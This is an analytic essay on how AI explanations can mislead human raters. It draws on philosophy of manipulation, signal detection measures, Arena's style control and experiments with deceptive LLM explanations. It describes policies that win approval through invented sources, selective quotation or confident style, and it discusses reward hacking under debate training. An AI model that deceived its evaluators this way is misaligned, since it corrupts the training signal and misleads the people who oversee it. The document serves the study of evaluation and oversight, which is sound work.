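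*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, treats deception as material misrepresentation, whether or not it is intended. "Material" means that a correction would plausibly change the user's understanding, reliance or decision. *ASSERT* considered counting only plainly false statements but rejected this because it would miss omissions and invented sources. Under its definition, the storm explanation is deceptive however it came about, since a rater who learned that the storm had passed would change the verdict. A correct answer that cites nonexistent study guides is also deceptive. An outcome test that looks only at the verdict would miss this second case, because the rater is right about the captain. But the rater is wrong about how well supported the answer is, and would rely on it less after a correction.

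### Trusting what someone says

Defining manipulation as bypassing a person's reasoning is too broad, because the definition would cover a great deal of ordinary trust. Klenk points out that people often accept testimony at face value once they consider the source credible. A traveller who asks a guard for the right platform doesn't weigh the guard's evidence, yet the guard has not manipulated the traveller.

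McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, argues that believing what someone says can be a response to reasons even if the believer isn't conscious of them. He uses the philosopher Neil Levy's example of an employer who enrols new staff in a pension scheme automatically. Enrolment isn't direct evidence about the scheme's returns, but it works as a recommendation, so an employee with grounds for thinking the employer means well has some evidence that the scheme is a good idea. By contrast, a picture of a fly in a urinal makes men aim better without recommending anything.

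The same reasoning applies to the study guides, which should raise a rater's confidence only if the model cites them more often when it is right. Suppose the model cites them for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A rater who starts out 50% confident that an answer is right should become 75% confident after seeing the citation, since 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If the model cites the guides for every answer, the rater should stay at 50%, even though the sentence and the answer are the same as before. Some debate experiments look for this difference by giving both sides the same rhetorical device.

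The testimony objection therefore defeats the simplest process test, which counts every appeal to authority as manipulative. But a bare appeal to authority is acceptable only if the rater has some grounds for trusting the source, and a rater who sees one answer from an unfamiliar model has very few.

### Good arguments that are still an imposition

Philosophers once commonly held that rational persuasion is always permissible, at least in medical ethics. McKenna disagrees, and borrows a case from the philosopher George Tsai. Peter wants his daughter Claire to go to law school instead of studying philosophy, and bombards her with arguments. Even if the arguments are good and Claire is rational to accept them, they come from her father while she is trying to make up her own mind, and the pressure changes how she deliberates. In McKenna's second case, a doctor presses a patient, Craig, to use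 a medical device. The doctor decides which treatments Craig can have, and has little to say about the inconvenience of living with the device. McKenna thinks both Peter and the doctor fail to respect the other person's ability to decide.

A paid rater has agreed to assess arguments and has no personal stake in why a fictional captain turned back. The objection is stronger when users rate advice about their own careers or health. Even then, the objection is that the explanation wrongs them, which it can do without making their estimates less accurate and so without inducing evaluator error.

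Good reasoning also doesn't guarantee a good result. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a case in which one person uses sound reasons to persuade another to give a child a nutritious meal, but neither can know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

Some people defend using bad means to reach a good result. The philosopher Stephen John argues that a scientist may sometimes give a policymaker an estimate that is more precise than the evidence allows, if an honest one would seem so complicated that the policymaker would ignore a well-established conclusion. McKenna grants that the stakes might justify this for climate change but doubts that the argument generalises, partly because suspicions of dishonesty already feed distrust of science. Model explanations carry a similar risk. A rater who catches a model adding false precision to a correct answer may start rejecting its other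 correct answers, so a practice that reduced rater error at first could later increase it.

### Whether anyone can define manipulation without human values

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone can define manipulation without also defining what people value. A clever manipulator simplifies, leaves out details and chooses what to emphasise, just as a good explainer does to help the listener. Requiring truthfulness doesn't separate the two, because someone can present all the true facts and still manipulate people by choosing their order. Armstrong concludes that the only difference is whether the listener ends up with a better understanding.

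That conclusion raises two problems. First, deciding which omissions were harmless means deciding what matters to the listener, which again requires a value judgment. Second, rewarding a system for producing understanding rewards it for putting people into a particular mental state, whereas the usual objection to manipulation concerns the means. Armstrong falls back on forbidding the most extreme practices and building AI whose values are close to human ones, so that it has less reason to manipulate.

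The colleague whose question prompted these remarks replied that they show only that naive definitions fail. A workable definition might still exist, though it might be too complex to grasp or split into several conflicting ones. This is logically right but does little to help a developer who has to decide what to reward. Doubt about the definition matters less for questions with a known answer, because an experimenter can check whether the evaluator's verdict improved without first settling what the evaluator values.

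The reply also argued that better understanding is not enough to rule out manipulation. In its example, a person chooses between two slot machines, or "arms" (a two-armed bandit problem), and always plays the one they expect to pay more.

| | First arm pays | Second arm pays | Person plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1/2 | 2/3 | |
| Person's first estimates | 1 | 2 | Second |
| Estimates after much data on the second arm | 1 | 2/3 | First |

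The person starts out far too optimistic about both arms but ranks them correctly, and so plays the second, which is better. Someone then gives the person a large amount of accurate data about that arm only. The person's total error falls from 1.83 to 0.5, but the first arm now looks better, so the person switches to it and earns 1/2 a turn instead of 2/3.

It doesn't take much data. Suppose that individual payouts vary as much as the person's initial uncertainty, with a variance of 1 for each. After n payouts averaging 2/3, the estimate for the second arm is

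(2 + 2n/3) / (n + 1)

This falls to 1 after three payouts and below 1 after four. Equal amounts of representative data on both arms would never have reversed the order. The reply adds that intentionally doing this to someone should count as manipulation, even though every number was true.

Under Tarsney's paired definitions, the data were not deceptive about the payouts, because they brought the gambler's beliefs about them closer to the truth, but they were manipulative, because they led to a worse choice. An outcome test has to specify which judgement it is about. A rater who overrates two answers and then reads an accurate criticism of only the better one may end up preferring the worse one, and pairwise feedback uses that preference for training. The gambler could still correct the choice, since three plays of the first arm averaging 1/2 would be enough to make the second look better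 again, but a rater usually moves on to the next task and never finds out.

### Guidance, manipulation and free will

In a later essay, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that the line is hard to draw because people trace an action back to whoever's free will seems to have started it. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the action seems to be Bob's, but if Bob tells the truth, it seems to be Ahmed's. This assumes that a person's wants have no causes, whereas Byrnes argues that even someone's deepest wants are caused by their biology and surroundings, including what other people tell them. People also call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

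Byrnes considers several possible repairs. One is to penalise an AI for changing what people want from what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. But plain facts change what people want, so this would penalise informing them. Another is to have the AI supply information without caring what anyone concludes from it. Byrnes finds this attractive but thinks it would ruin explanations. Teaching someone a new and counterintuitive idea requires noticing where they are confused and trying again, which means caring whether they end up understanding.

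Klenk objects to explainers who don't care whether they reveal reasons, and Byrnes argues that an explainer who doesn't care what the listener concludes won't explain well. Neither objection rules out an explainer who tries hard to make the evaluator understand but doesn't try to make them approve. Training on evaluators' ratings, however, rewards approval, and the two goals diverge whenever the policy's answer is wrong.

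Commenters on the essay thought it too pessimistic. One wrote that many cases are clear-cut, even if borderline ones are not. Another described deception, without mentioning free will, as one party communicating falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give someone else false beliefs, which that person then acts on in a way that serves the first party. That description adequately covers the invented log entry. Byrnes worries mainly about AI that changes people's goals, but a rater deciding why a captain turned back has no goals at stake in the answer.

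### Doubts about the full-information judgement

This kind of objection also applies to the standard behind the outcome test. Armstrong's remark about the order of true facts implies that "all the relevant evidence" may not determine a single verdict. Suppose the line about the weather favors the storm over the forged orders by three to one, and the signatures favor the forged orders over the storm by nine to one. Starting from even odds, an ideal reasoner ends at three to one for the forged orders, or 75%, whichever line comes first.

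Now suppose a person gives evidence against their current view only half its weight, so that ninefold evidence counts as threefold. If they read about the weather first, the signatures bring them back only to 50%. If they read about the signatures first, they end at about 84%, even though they have seen the same evidence. The full-information judgement is 75%, because by definition it includes the skill to use the evidence. But the more skill we add, the less that judgement is the actual evaluator's own.

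Values that change with learning are a harder problem. If Claire asks a chatbot which course to take, a rating of its advice depends on what she wants from a career. Three years of philosophy might lead her to value a different kind of life than three years of law would, and she might be well informed either way. Whether she is glad of the advice afterwards is not a reliable test, because, as Byrnes notes, a brainwashed person is glad afterwards too. Byrnes thinks it is worth exploring a standard based on the conclusions a person would reach with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, but isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result or that people would be happy with it. A commenter suggested adding up all the paths a person's values might take, but conceded that this would need many judgement calls.

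Informed people disagree on some questions, such as the policies in the DeepMind studies. On these questions, a researcher can measure how far opinions moved but not whether they improved. The process test is more useful here because some faults don't depend on the answer. For example, inventing a statistic about a tax is wrong whether or not the tax is a good idea. These doubts matter little for the story about the captain, because the passage settles the question.

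### Right verdicts for bad reasons

The rater who trusts the study guides ends up believing the truth, but for a weak reason. That does no harm to a reader who only wanted to know why the captain turned back. It matters if the rater's verdict becomes training data, because the data doesn't record the reason.

Suppose raters accept 50% of answers without support and 75% of answers that cite an authority, whether the answers are right or wrong. The policy can then raise its acceptance rate by 25 percentage points by citing an authority. Reading the passage more carefully doesn't help, because raters accept right answers no more often than wrong ones. This is true even if every answer in the first round of training happens to be right, as with the policy that guesses first and looks for a quotation afterwards.

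Suppose instead that raters look up quotations, and accept 75% of right answers that quote the passage but only 40% of wrong ones. Being right now raises the acceptance rate by 35 percentage points. The effect on training depends on how easily a wrong answer could get the same support. Any answer can claim that the study guides agree, and an invented log entry works until somebody looks for it. It is much harder to find a real line that settles the question in favor of an answer the passage contradicts. An appeal to authority can also be hard to use for a wrong answer if the rater can confirm it and the policy can't fake it, as with a report from a testing program that the policy can't edit.

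Quoting good evidence isn't enough. McKenna warns that a message may contain sound arguments and still succeed for another reason, such as fitting what the reader already believed. A rater who sees quotation marks and clicks "correct" without looking anything up has rewarded the use of quotation marks. The training signal would then be as poor as the one from the study guides, even though the verdict on the forged orders was right and the explanation was a model of rational persuasion.

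Manipulation can also harm the evaluator's later judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives, as one example of a manipulative tactic, making a person doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on the manipulator's advice. A model could tell a rater that the passage is too subtle to judge in three minutes and that they should trust its answer. If that answer is the forged orders, the rater's estimate improves, but the rater has also moved towards the habitual deference that Shah and colleagues warn about.

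## How to measure whether a presentation improves judgement

The simplest measure of an explanation is the approval rate, the share of answers that raters accept, but it rises whether the explanation informs raters or misleads them. To tell these effects apart, an experimenter has to know which answers are right and count acceptances of right and wrong answers separately.

Suppose raters judge answers about many stories like the one about the ship's captain, and the answers come in three versions. One version has no explanation. Style A quotes lines from the passage and tells the rater where to find them. Style B argues fluently and confidently but gives the rater nothing to look up. The figures are invented:

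| | Raters accept, of right answers | Raters accept, of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 30% |
| Style A | 80% | 20% |
| Style B | 80% | 50% |

A study that tested only right answers would find the two styles equally good. On wrong answers, style A reduces false acceptances by 10 percentage points, while style B increases them by 20.

If 80% of the policy's answers are right, raters approve 54% of all answers without explanations, 68% with style A and 74% with style B. If only 20% are right, the figures are 36%, 32% and 56%. Style A lowers approval in the second case because most of the answers are wrong and it helps raters reject more of the wrong ones. A developer who chose by approval rate would pick style B in both cases, and training on approval would push the policy toward it too.

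### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory separates two factors that both affect a person's verdict, which are how well they can tell the cases apart and how readily they say yes.

The theory assumes that each answer leaves the rater with an impression of how right it looks. Impressions of right answers form a bell curve around some average, and impressions of wrong answers form an equally wide bell curve around a lower average. The rater says "correct" whenever the impression is above a cut-off. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages. The acceptance threshold, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between them. An experimenter can calculate both from the acceptance rates:

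d′ = z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

c = −½ × [z(acceptance of right answers) + z(acceptance of wrong answers)]

The function z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The value of c is positive for a strict rater and negative for a lenient one.

Without explanations, d′ is 0.253 − (−0.524), or about 0.78, and c is 0.14. Style A raises d′ to 1.68 and moves c to 0. Style B raises d′ only to 0.84 but moves c to −0.42. Almost all of style B's effect is on the threshold, so raters say "correct" more often but are hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

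An experiment of ordinary size couldn't detect the small rise in d′ under style B. If raters judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers in each version, the standard error of a difference in d′ is roughly 0.27. Style A's gain of 0.91 is more than three times that, but style B's gain is only 0.06, and distinguishing it from zero would take several thousand answers of each kind.

Pooling raters can also distort d′. A lenient rater who accepts 98% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a d′ of 2.05, and so does a strict rater who accepts 50% and 2%. Their combined rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.29. An explanation that brought the two raters' thresholds together would therefore raise the pooled d′ even if neither rater had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it is safer to calculate d′ for each rater and then average. d′ also assumes that impressions of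 right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal spread. If impressions of wrong answers vary more, a change of threshold alone can change d′.

The gap between the acceptance rates of correct and incorrect answers also matters for training. It is 30 percentage points without explanations, 60 with style A and 30 with style B.

### How often the policy is right

Most people would look first at accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. Accuracy depends on the mix of answers that raters see:

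| Share of answers that are right | No explanation | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 80% | 74% |
| 50% | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| 20% | 68% | 80% | 56% |

Style B makes raters 20 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. When 80% of the answers are right, raters' accuracy rises by 12 points, because they gain 16 points on the right answers and lose 4 on the wrong ones. When only 20% are right, accuracy falls by 12 points. Like the fluent style that raised every rating by 3 points, style B looks helpful only when the model is mostly right. A developer who tested it on easy questions would see accuracy improve and then use it on hard questions, where it lowers accuracy.

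Being lenient isn't always a mistake. A rater who knows that a policy is right 80% of the time should give it the benefit of the doubt. Accepting every answer without reading it would score 80%, which is as high as the score with style A and higher than the score with style B. But the raters in the example became lenient because of the tone of the explanations, which would have been the same if the policy had usually been wrong.

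When half the answers are right, accuracy is 65% with or without style B, but the mistakes differ. Out of 100 answers, raters without explanations wrongly accept 15 and wrongly reject 20. With style B they wrongly accept 25 and wrongly reject 10. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, consider false acceptances worse for training, because they teach a policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas false rejections only withhold reward from good answers. This slightly understates the harm of false rejections. The broken checker that rejected a common way of setting off formulas taught a model to stop using it, and raters who systematically reject careful, qualified answers could teach a policy to stop qualifying. Still, their argument is a good reason to publish both error rates and not just the total.

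### Other measures

Elasky and colleagues compare debate with consultancy by macro-F1, which is the average of a judge's F1 scores for right answers and for wrong ones. The F1 score for right answers, for example, is the harmonic mean of the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of accepted answers that are right, so it is low if either share is low. Elasky and colleagues rejected accuracy because it would reward judges who default to one verdict, and consultancy in particular makes judges agree with whoever is arguing. The rater who accepts everything from a policy that is right 80% of the time has a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

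Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses. If TA and FA are the numbers of true and false acceptances, and TR and FR the numbers of true and false rejections, then

MCC = (TA × TR − FA × FR) / √[(TA + FA)(TA + FR)(TR + FA)(TR + FR)]

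The measures give different pictures of style B:

| Measure | 80% right: none → style B | 20% right: none → style B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 54% → 74% | 36% → 56% |
| Accuracy | 62% → 74% | 68% → 56% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.57 → 0.63 | 0.60 → 0.53 |
| MCC | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| d′ | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.78 → 0.84 |

Macro-F1 can detect a rater who never reads, but it is still higher for style B when the policy is mostly right. MCC barely changes in either column, which fairly reflects how little style B helps raters tell right answers from wrong ones. For the same reason, it doesn't show that raters now accept 50% of the wrong answers instead of 30%.

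MCC also changes with the share of right answers, though less than accuracy does. If a policy improves from 50% right to 95% right while raters still accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, MCC falls from 0.31 to 0.16. Kenton and colleagues use a falling MCC during training as their sign of reward hacking, so they need to rule out a fall caused only by a change in the share of right answers. Their other figures do this, since in their run without a critic, reward rose while the policy's accuracy fell. If the judge had still accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers, the worsening policy would have received less reward.

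Some experimenters ask raters for a probability instead of a verdict and check whether the raters are calibrated, meaning that answers they rate 70% likely to be right are right about 70% of the time. Calibration shows whether raters are overconfident, but a rater who knows nothing about the individual answers can be perfectly calibrated by giving 80% to every answer from a policy that is right 80% of the time. An explanation that persuaded raters to trust the policy's track record and stop reading the answers could therefore improve their calibration while leaving them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

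Judging time has a similar weakness. If raters finish in one minute instead of three, the explanation may have led them to the decisive line, or it may have convinced them not to check. Faster judging counts in the explanation's favour only if d′ has not fallen.

### A sound design

The basic comparison is between the same answer with and without its explanation. If the explained answers are also better, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanation. Raters would remember an answer they had already judged, so the experimenter should assign versions at random and show each rater some questions with explanations and different questions without them. Failures to finish can also make the groups unequal. Elasky and colleagues therefore compared formats only on questions for which every format had produced a valid result.

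Wrong answers need explanations as good as those for the right answers, produced by the same policy under the same instructions. The experimenter can tell the policy to argue for a wrong answer, which gives a right and a wrong answer to the same question. But a model may argue badly for an answer it would not have chosen, and Elasky and colleagues avoided assigned positions because they make consultancy look artificially weak. The experimenter can also wait for the policy's own mistakes. These are the mistakes that training would reward, but they occur mostly on hard questions, so a low d′ may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. Experimenters should collect both kinds of wrong answer if resources allow.

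Raters should record an estimate before they see the explanation. If acceptance of right answers rises from 60% to 80%, that could mean that 20 raters in 100 switched to accepting the answer, or that 35 did and 15 others switched to rejecting it. Only the earlier estimates can show which happened. But writing down an estimate may make people reluctant to abandon it, so another group should see the explanation without recording an estimate first.

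The reference verdict should come from an answer key or from experts who have the whole passage and plenty of time. The experts should reach their verdict before they read the policy's explanation, because it may mislead them too, and then check the explanation itself. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the judge had to decide only whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. That verdict is easy to check, but a right answer with faulty reasoning counts as a success.

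A presentation that improves judgement before training may not do so afterwards. Suppose raters accept 80% of right answers in style A but only 20% of wrong ones, because the policy usually quotes lines that don't support the wrong answers. A policy trained on these raters' approval may learn to find lines that seem to support them, such as the one about the weather. If raters then accept 45% of wrong answers and still accept 80% of right ones, d′ has dropped from 1.68 to 0.97, although the explanations still quote the passage and say where to look. The experimenter must therefore repeat the measurement after optimisation. Kenton and colleagues did this throughout training on held-out questions, and used the known answers only to measure the judge, not to reward the policy. Where training is too expensive, a rougher test is to generate many explanations of each answer, keep the one raters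 like best, and measure d′ again on the explanations kept.

Finally, the measurement should account for the explanation's drawbacks. A rater who has three minutes and spends one on the explanation has two left for the passage. The comparison group should get all three minutes for the passage, so that any loss of checking time counts against the explanation. The comparison should also match the amount of computation. Elasky and colleagues tested whether adding a second, independent consultant, with a similar amount of extra computation, could help the judge as much as adding a critic. If the explanation makes the answer worse for the person who asked, for instance by burying it, that is a loss even when every verdict is right.

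### Questions with no known answer

Much of what language models write can't be checked against a known correct answer. Experts with plenty of time can still provide a reference judgement, and how often they disagree indicates how far to trust it. Using a stronger model instead could bias the reference, because the model may share the policy's habits and rate them as quality. Arena, a company that ranks models by public vote, reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

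An experimenter can learn something about false acceptances without knowing the right answers, by using pairs of answers that contradict each other. Some raters see the forged orders with an explanation, and others see the storm with an equally good one. At most one of these answers can be right. In style B, the acceptance rates of the two answers add up to 130% on average. Raters can't accept more than 100% of the right answers, so they must accept at least 30% of the wrong ones. The true figure in the example is 50%. The test can show that raters are too lenient, but it can't measure how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, because the two rates add up to 100% in style A and would also do so if every rater tossed a coin.

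Another option is to plant errors. The experimenter takes an answer that the experts endorse, changes one step so that the conclusion no longer follows, and has the policy explain the altered version. This provides an answer known to be wrong, which is useful in a field where few answers are known to be right. The drawback is that planted errors are limited to those people can think of, so they may differ from a trained policy's errors, which are the ones that got past its evaluators.

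Most researchers run their experiments where answers are known and hope that the results carry over to questions where they aren't. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic puzzles for this reason, and they call the transfer to fuzzier fields a hypothesis that needs further work. Raters can run a program or look up a quotation, but they may have no comparable way to check an essay on tax policy. An explanation style that produced a high d′ by making answers easier to check could lose that advantage on such essays.

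### Style control on a public leaderboard

The largest attempt to separate presentation from substance does not use answer keys. On Arena's website (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction for presentation called style control in August 2024.

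The ordinary ranking uses the same rule as a reward model, except that each model has one score, its strength, instead of a score for each response. Style control adds further terms:

P(left model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(difference in strength + style effect))

The style effect is the sum of contributions from four features: length, headers, bold text and lists. Each contribution is the difference between the two answers on that feature, multiplied by a coefficient. The regression estimates the coefficients and the models' strengths together from all the votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang divide the difference in length by the total length of both answers, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by about 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33.

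Length mattered far more than formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which later added emoji and emotional tone to the correction, reports a length coefficient of 0.238, about eight times the coefficient for headers. The coefficients for lists and bold text were lower still. When Li and colleagues first applied the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

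A style-controlled score estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long and as heavily formatted as its opponent's. This correction is right if longer answers win votes simply because they look thorough, but explaining an answer also makes it longer. The answer that quotes the line about the captain's signatures is longer than the bare answer "forged orders", and a voter may prefer it because the quotation let them check it. The regression can't distinguish that vote from a vote for padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of written-out reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

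Suppose a fixed amount of extra length raises an answer's score by 0.10 when it is padding and by 0.38 when it is useful explanation, and both are equally common. The regression finds an average effect of 0.24 and subtracts it from both scores. The gain for the model that explains falls from 0.38 to 0.14, and the model that pads scores 0.14 lower than if it had been brief. The correction is therefore wrong for both models, although it matches the average effect. Kenton and colleagues met a similar trade-off when they limited critiques to at most 150 words. The limit stopped the critic from winning through length alone, but they note that it also kept critics from making their points with enough nuance and clarity.

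The four features also omit other influences on voters. Miroyan and colleagues (2026) found in *Search Arena* that the number of citations in an answer influenced voters even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. The original regression has no term for citations, so it can count that influence as part of a model's strength. But adding one would also penalise models whose citations are sound. *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes a rival leaderboard from Scale AI, controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Loading time is safer to control for, because a slow answer is no less likely to be true.

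Arena still uses style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard went back to ranking without it by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. This implies that style control was the default on other leaderboards. By April 2026, Arena was publishing the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for the advantage an answer gets from appearing on the left, and for the advantage a model gets when the earlier part of the conversation was written by a model from the same company.

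Arena no longer treats style as something to eliminate. In July 2026 it wrote that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," because communicating well is part of the job. But it worries that style may hide errors, so it began to look for them directly. Its system extracts the claims in each answer that someone could verify on the web, and search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, which counts for 25% of a combined ranking that users can switch on. By July 2026, Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims and found only a weak positive correlation between the factual scores and the votes.

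This comes closer to measuring induced error than subtracting an average effect of length does, but it checks claims one at a time. An answer with one true claim and one false one averages 50%, and adding eight trivial truths would raise the average to 90%. A real but selective quotation, like the one about the weather, would count as true.

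## Readers shown explanations of right and wrong answers

Styles A and B are hypothetical, but several research groups have run the experiment they illustrate. None of them trained a model on the readers' verdicts.

### Explanations written to order

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI model. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each participant saw one right and one wrong answer in each of four forms: alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, and with both.

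The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why an answer was correct, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so that both explanations would have the same structure.

| Readers saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
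| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. The acceptance threshold, c, fell by 0.25, about three times its standard error. Discrimination, d′, rose by 0.17, but its standard error is about 0.16, so the rise could easily be due to chance. These figures come from pooled rates because each participant saw only one answer of each kind. ChatGPT's explanations therefore worked much like style B.

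A negative d′ means that readers agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Readers' hunches about these questions tended to be wrong, and the explanations did little to correct them.

Readers also felt equally well informed whether the explained answer was right or wrong. They rated how well the response justified its answer at 5.52 on a seven-point scale when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Without explanations or sources, they wanted to ask a follow-up question about 71% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures fell to 28%.

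Explanations could still make readers more accurate overall, since readers gained more accuracy on right answers than they lost on wrong ones. On these figures, explanations help if Theta is right more than about 30% of the time, which is easy for a current chatbot. When the answers already have sources, explanations raise agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong answers by 8.7, so Theta would have to be right more than 57% of the time for explanations to help.

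### Sources and contradictions

Adding sources alone raised d′ by 0.49, about three standard errors, and hardly changed the threshold, which is closer to style A. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links probably explain only part of the difference.

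The sources were also unusually good. They came from the search engine Perplexity and were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when the answer was wrong. A reader who opened one could find that it contradicted Theta, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta for this reason. A policy that picks its own citations could leave out the pages that contradict it, just as the storm explanation left out a key line.

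Three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction, while none of the explanations of right answers did. The one about Brazil included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, or about half. Readers agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory explanations, even though the explanations' own statements ruled out their conclusions, and with 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. The researchers found these contradictions rather than planting them, so some other feature of those three questions may explain part of the difference.

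### People explaining what they believe

*Explanations* (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2024) studied people explaining answers they had chosen themselves, whereas ChatGPT argued for whichever answer it was given. In this economics experiment, 466 Americans answered 15 financial questions and recorded a spoken explanation of each answer, producing 6,910 recordings with a median length of 26 seconds. One question was what happens to the buying power of savings that earn 2.5% a year when inflation is 3%. Speakers could earn a bonus only if a listener ended up with the right answer, so they had no reason to push an answer they doubted.

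Another 1,103 people answered the same questions. After answering each question, they learned which answer a speaker had chosen, usually heard the speaker's explanation as well, and then answered again. The table gives the share of listeners who switched to the speaker's answer among those who initially disagreed, because explanations can influence them most. The last two rows come from follow-up experiments with new listeners.

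| Listeners received | Speaker right, listener wrong | Speaker wrong, listener right |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 42.8% | 23.1% |
| Choice and spoken explanation | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Choice and transcript | 50.9% | 22.0% |
| Choice and speaker's stated confidence | 43.4% | 22.4% |

Explanations helped truths spread but did not stop falsehoods from spreading. Among all listeners, including those who already agreed with the speaker, the share of right answers rose from 55% to 60% when they learned only the speaker's choice and from 55% to 63% when they also heard the explanation. The 2024 version of *Explanations* calls the benefit of explanations strong, while the 2026 version says only that they "somewhat" improve average accuracy. Both versions include the finding about truths and falsehoods.

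With spoken explanations, listeners became better at telling right answers from wrong ones and also readier to switch. If a switch counts as accepting the speaker's answer, d′ (how well listeners tell right from wrong) rises from 0.55 with the choice alone to 0.89 with a spoken explanation, while c (their reluctance to switch) falls from 0.46 to 0.30. Some of this d′ reflects what listeners knew beforehand, since those who heard a wrong speaker had started out right, but that is equally true with and without explanations. Both changes increased switching to right answers but offset each other for wrong answers, so a similar rate of switching to wrong answers doesn't mean that listeners learned nothing from the explanations.

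Research assistants identified the arguments in each recording, and Graeber and colleagues sorted the recordings by the best argument in each. *Annotation Scheme and Survey Instructions for "Explanations"* (2025) gives examples from a question about whether actively managed investment funds outperform passive ones. A sound argument was that active funds charge higher fees, and a fallacious one was that their managers can predict the market. One speaker offered the irrelevant argument that "actively sounds better than passively".

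| Best argument | Share of explanations, speaker right | Share of explanations, speaker wrong | Effect on switching, speaker right | Effect on switching, speaker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 55.8% | 4.7% | +18.8 points | Too few to judge |
| Fallacious | 10.5% | 51.0% | +12.1 | +4.6 |
| Irrelevant | 17.7% | 22.6% | +4.5 | −10.1 |
| None | 16.0% | 21.8% | +3.5 | −2.3 |

The average effect for wrong answers was close to zero because fallacious arguments misled people, while irrelevant ones made them less likely to choose the wrong answer. One very persuasive fallacy was that active funds can watch the market and react to it. More than half the speakers who wrongly favoured active funds used this argument, and it raised switching by 32 points.

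The quality of the arguments accounts for at most a quarter of the difference between explanations of right and wrong answers. Richness was a better predictor. GPT-4 rated it from 0 to 10 by how detailed, comprehensive, well structured and nuanced an explanation was. Explanations of right answers were richer by 0.76 standard deviations, which accounts for about 60% of the difference. The two shares may overlap. Graeber and colleagues did not assign richness at random, so they can't rule out that something else about the rich explanations persuaded listeners. If richness was the cause, listeners were relying on a cue that worked because speakers who were right had more to say, whereas a language model can write a detailed explanation of almost anything.

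### Deceptive explanations of headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) made honest and deceptive explanations as alike as they could. GPT-3 completed the sentences "This is true because…" and "This is false because…" for true and false news headlines. The researchers kept the most relevant and least repetitive completions, which gave them one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. The two sets did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

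In the experiment, 589 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from the AI and could then revise their ratings. Some got only a label, "true" or "false", and others also got an explanation. Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

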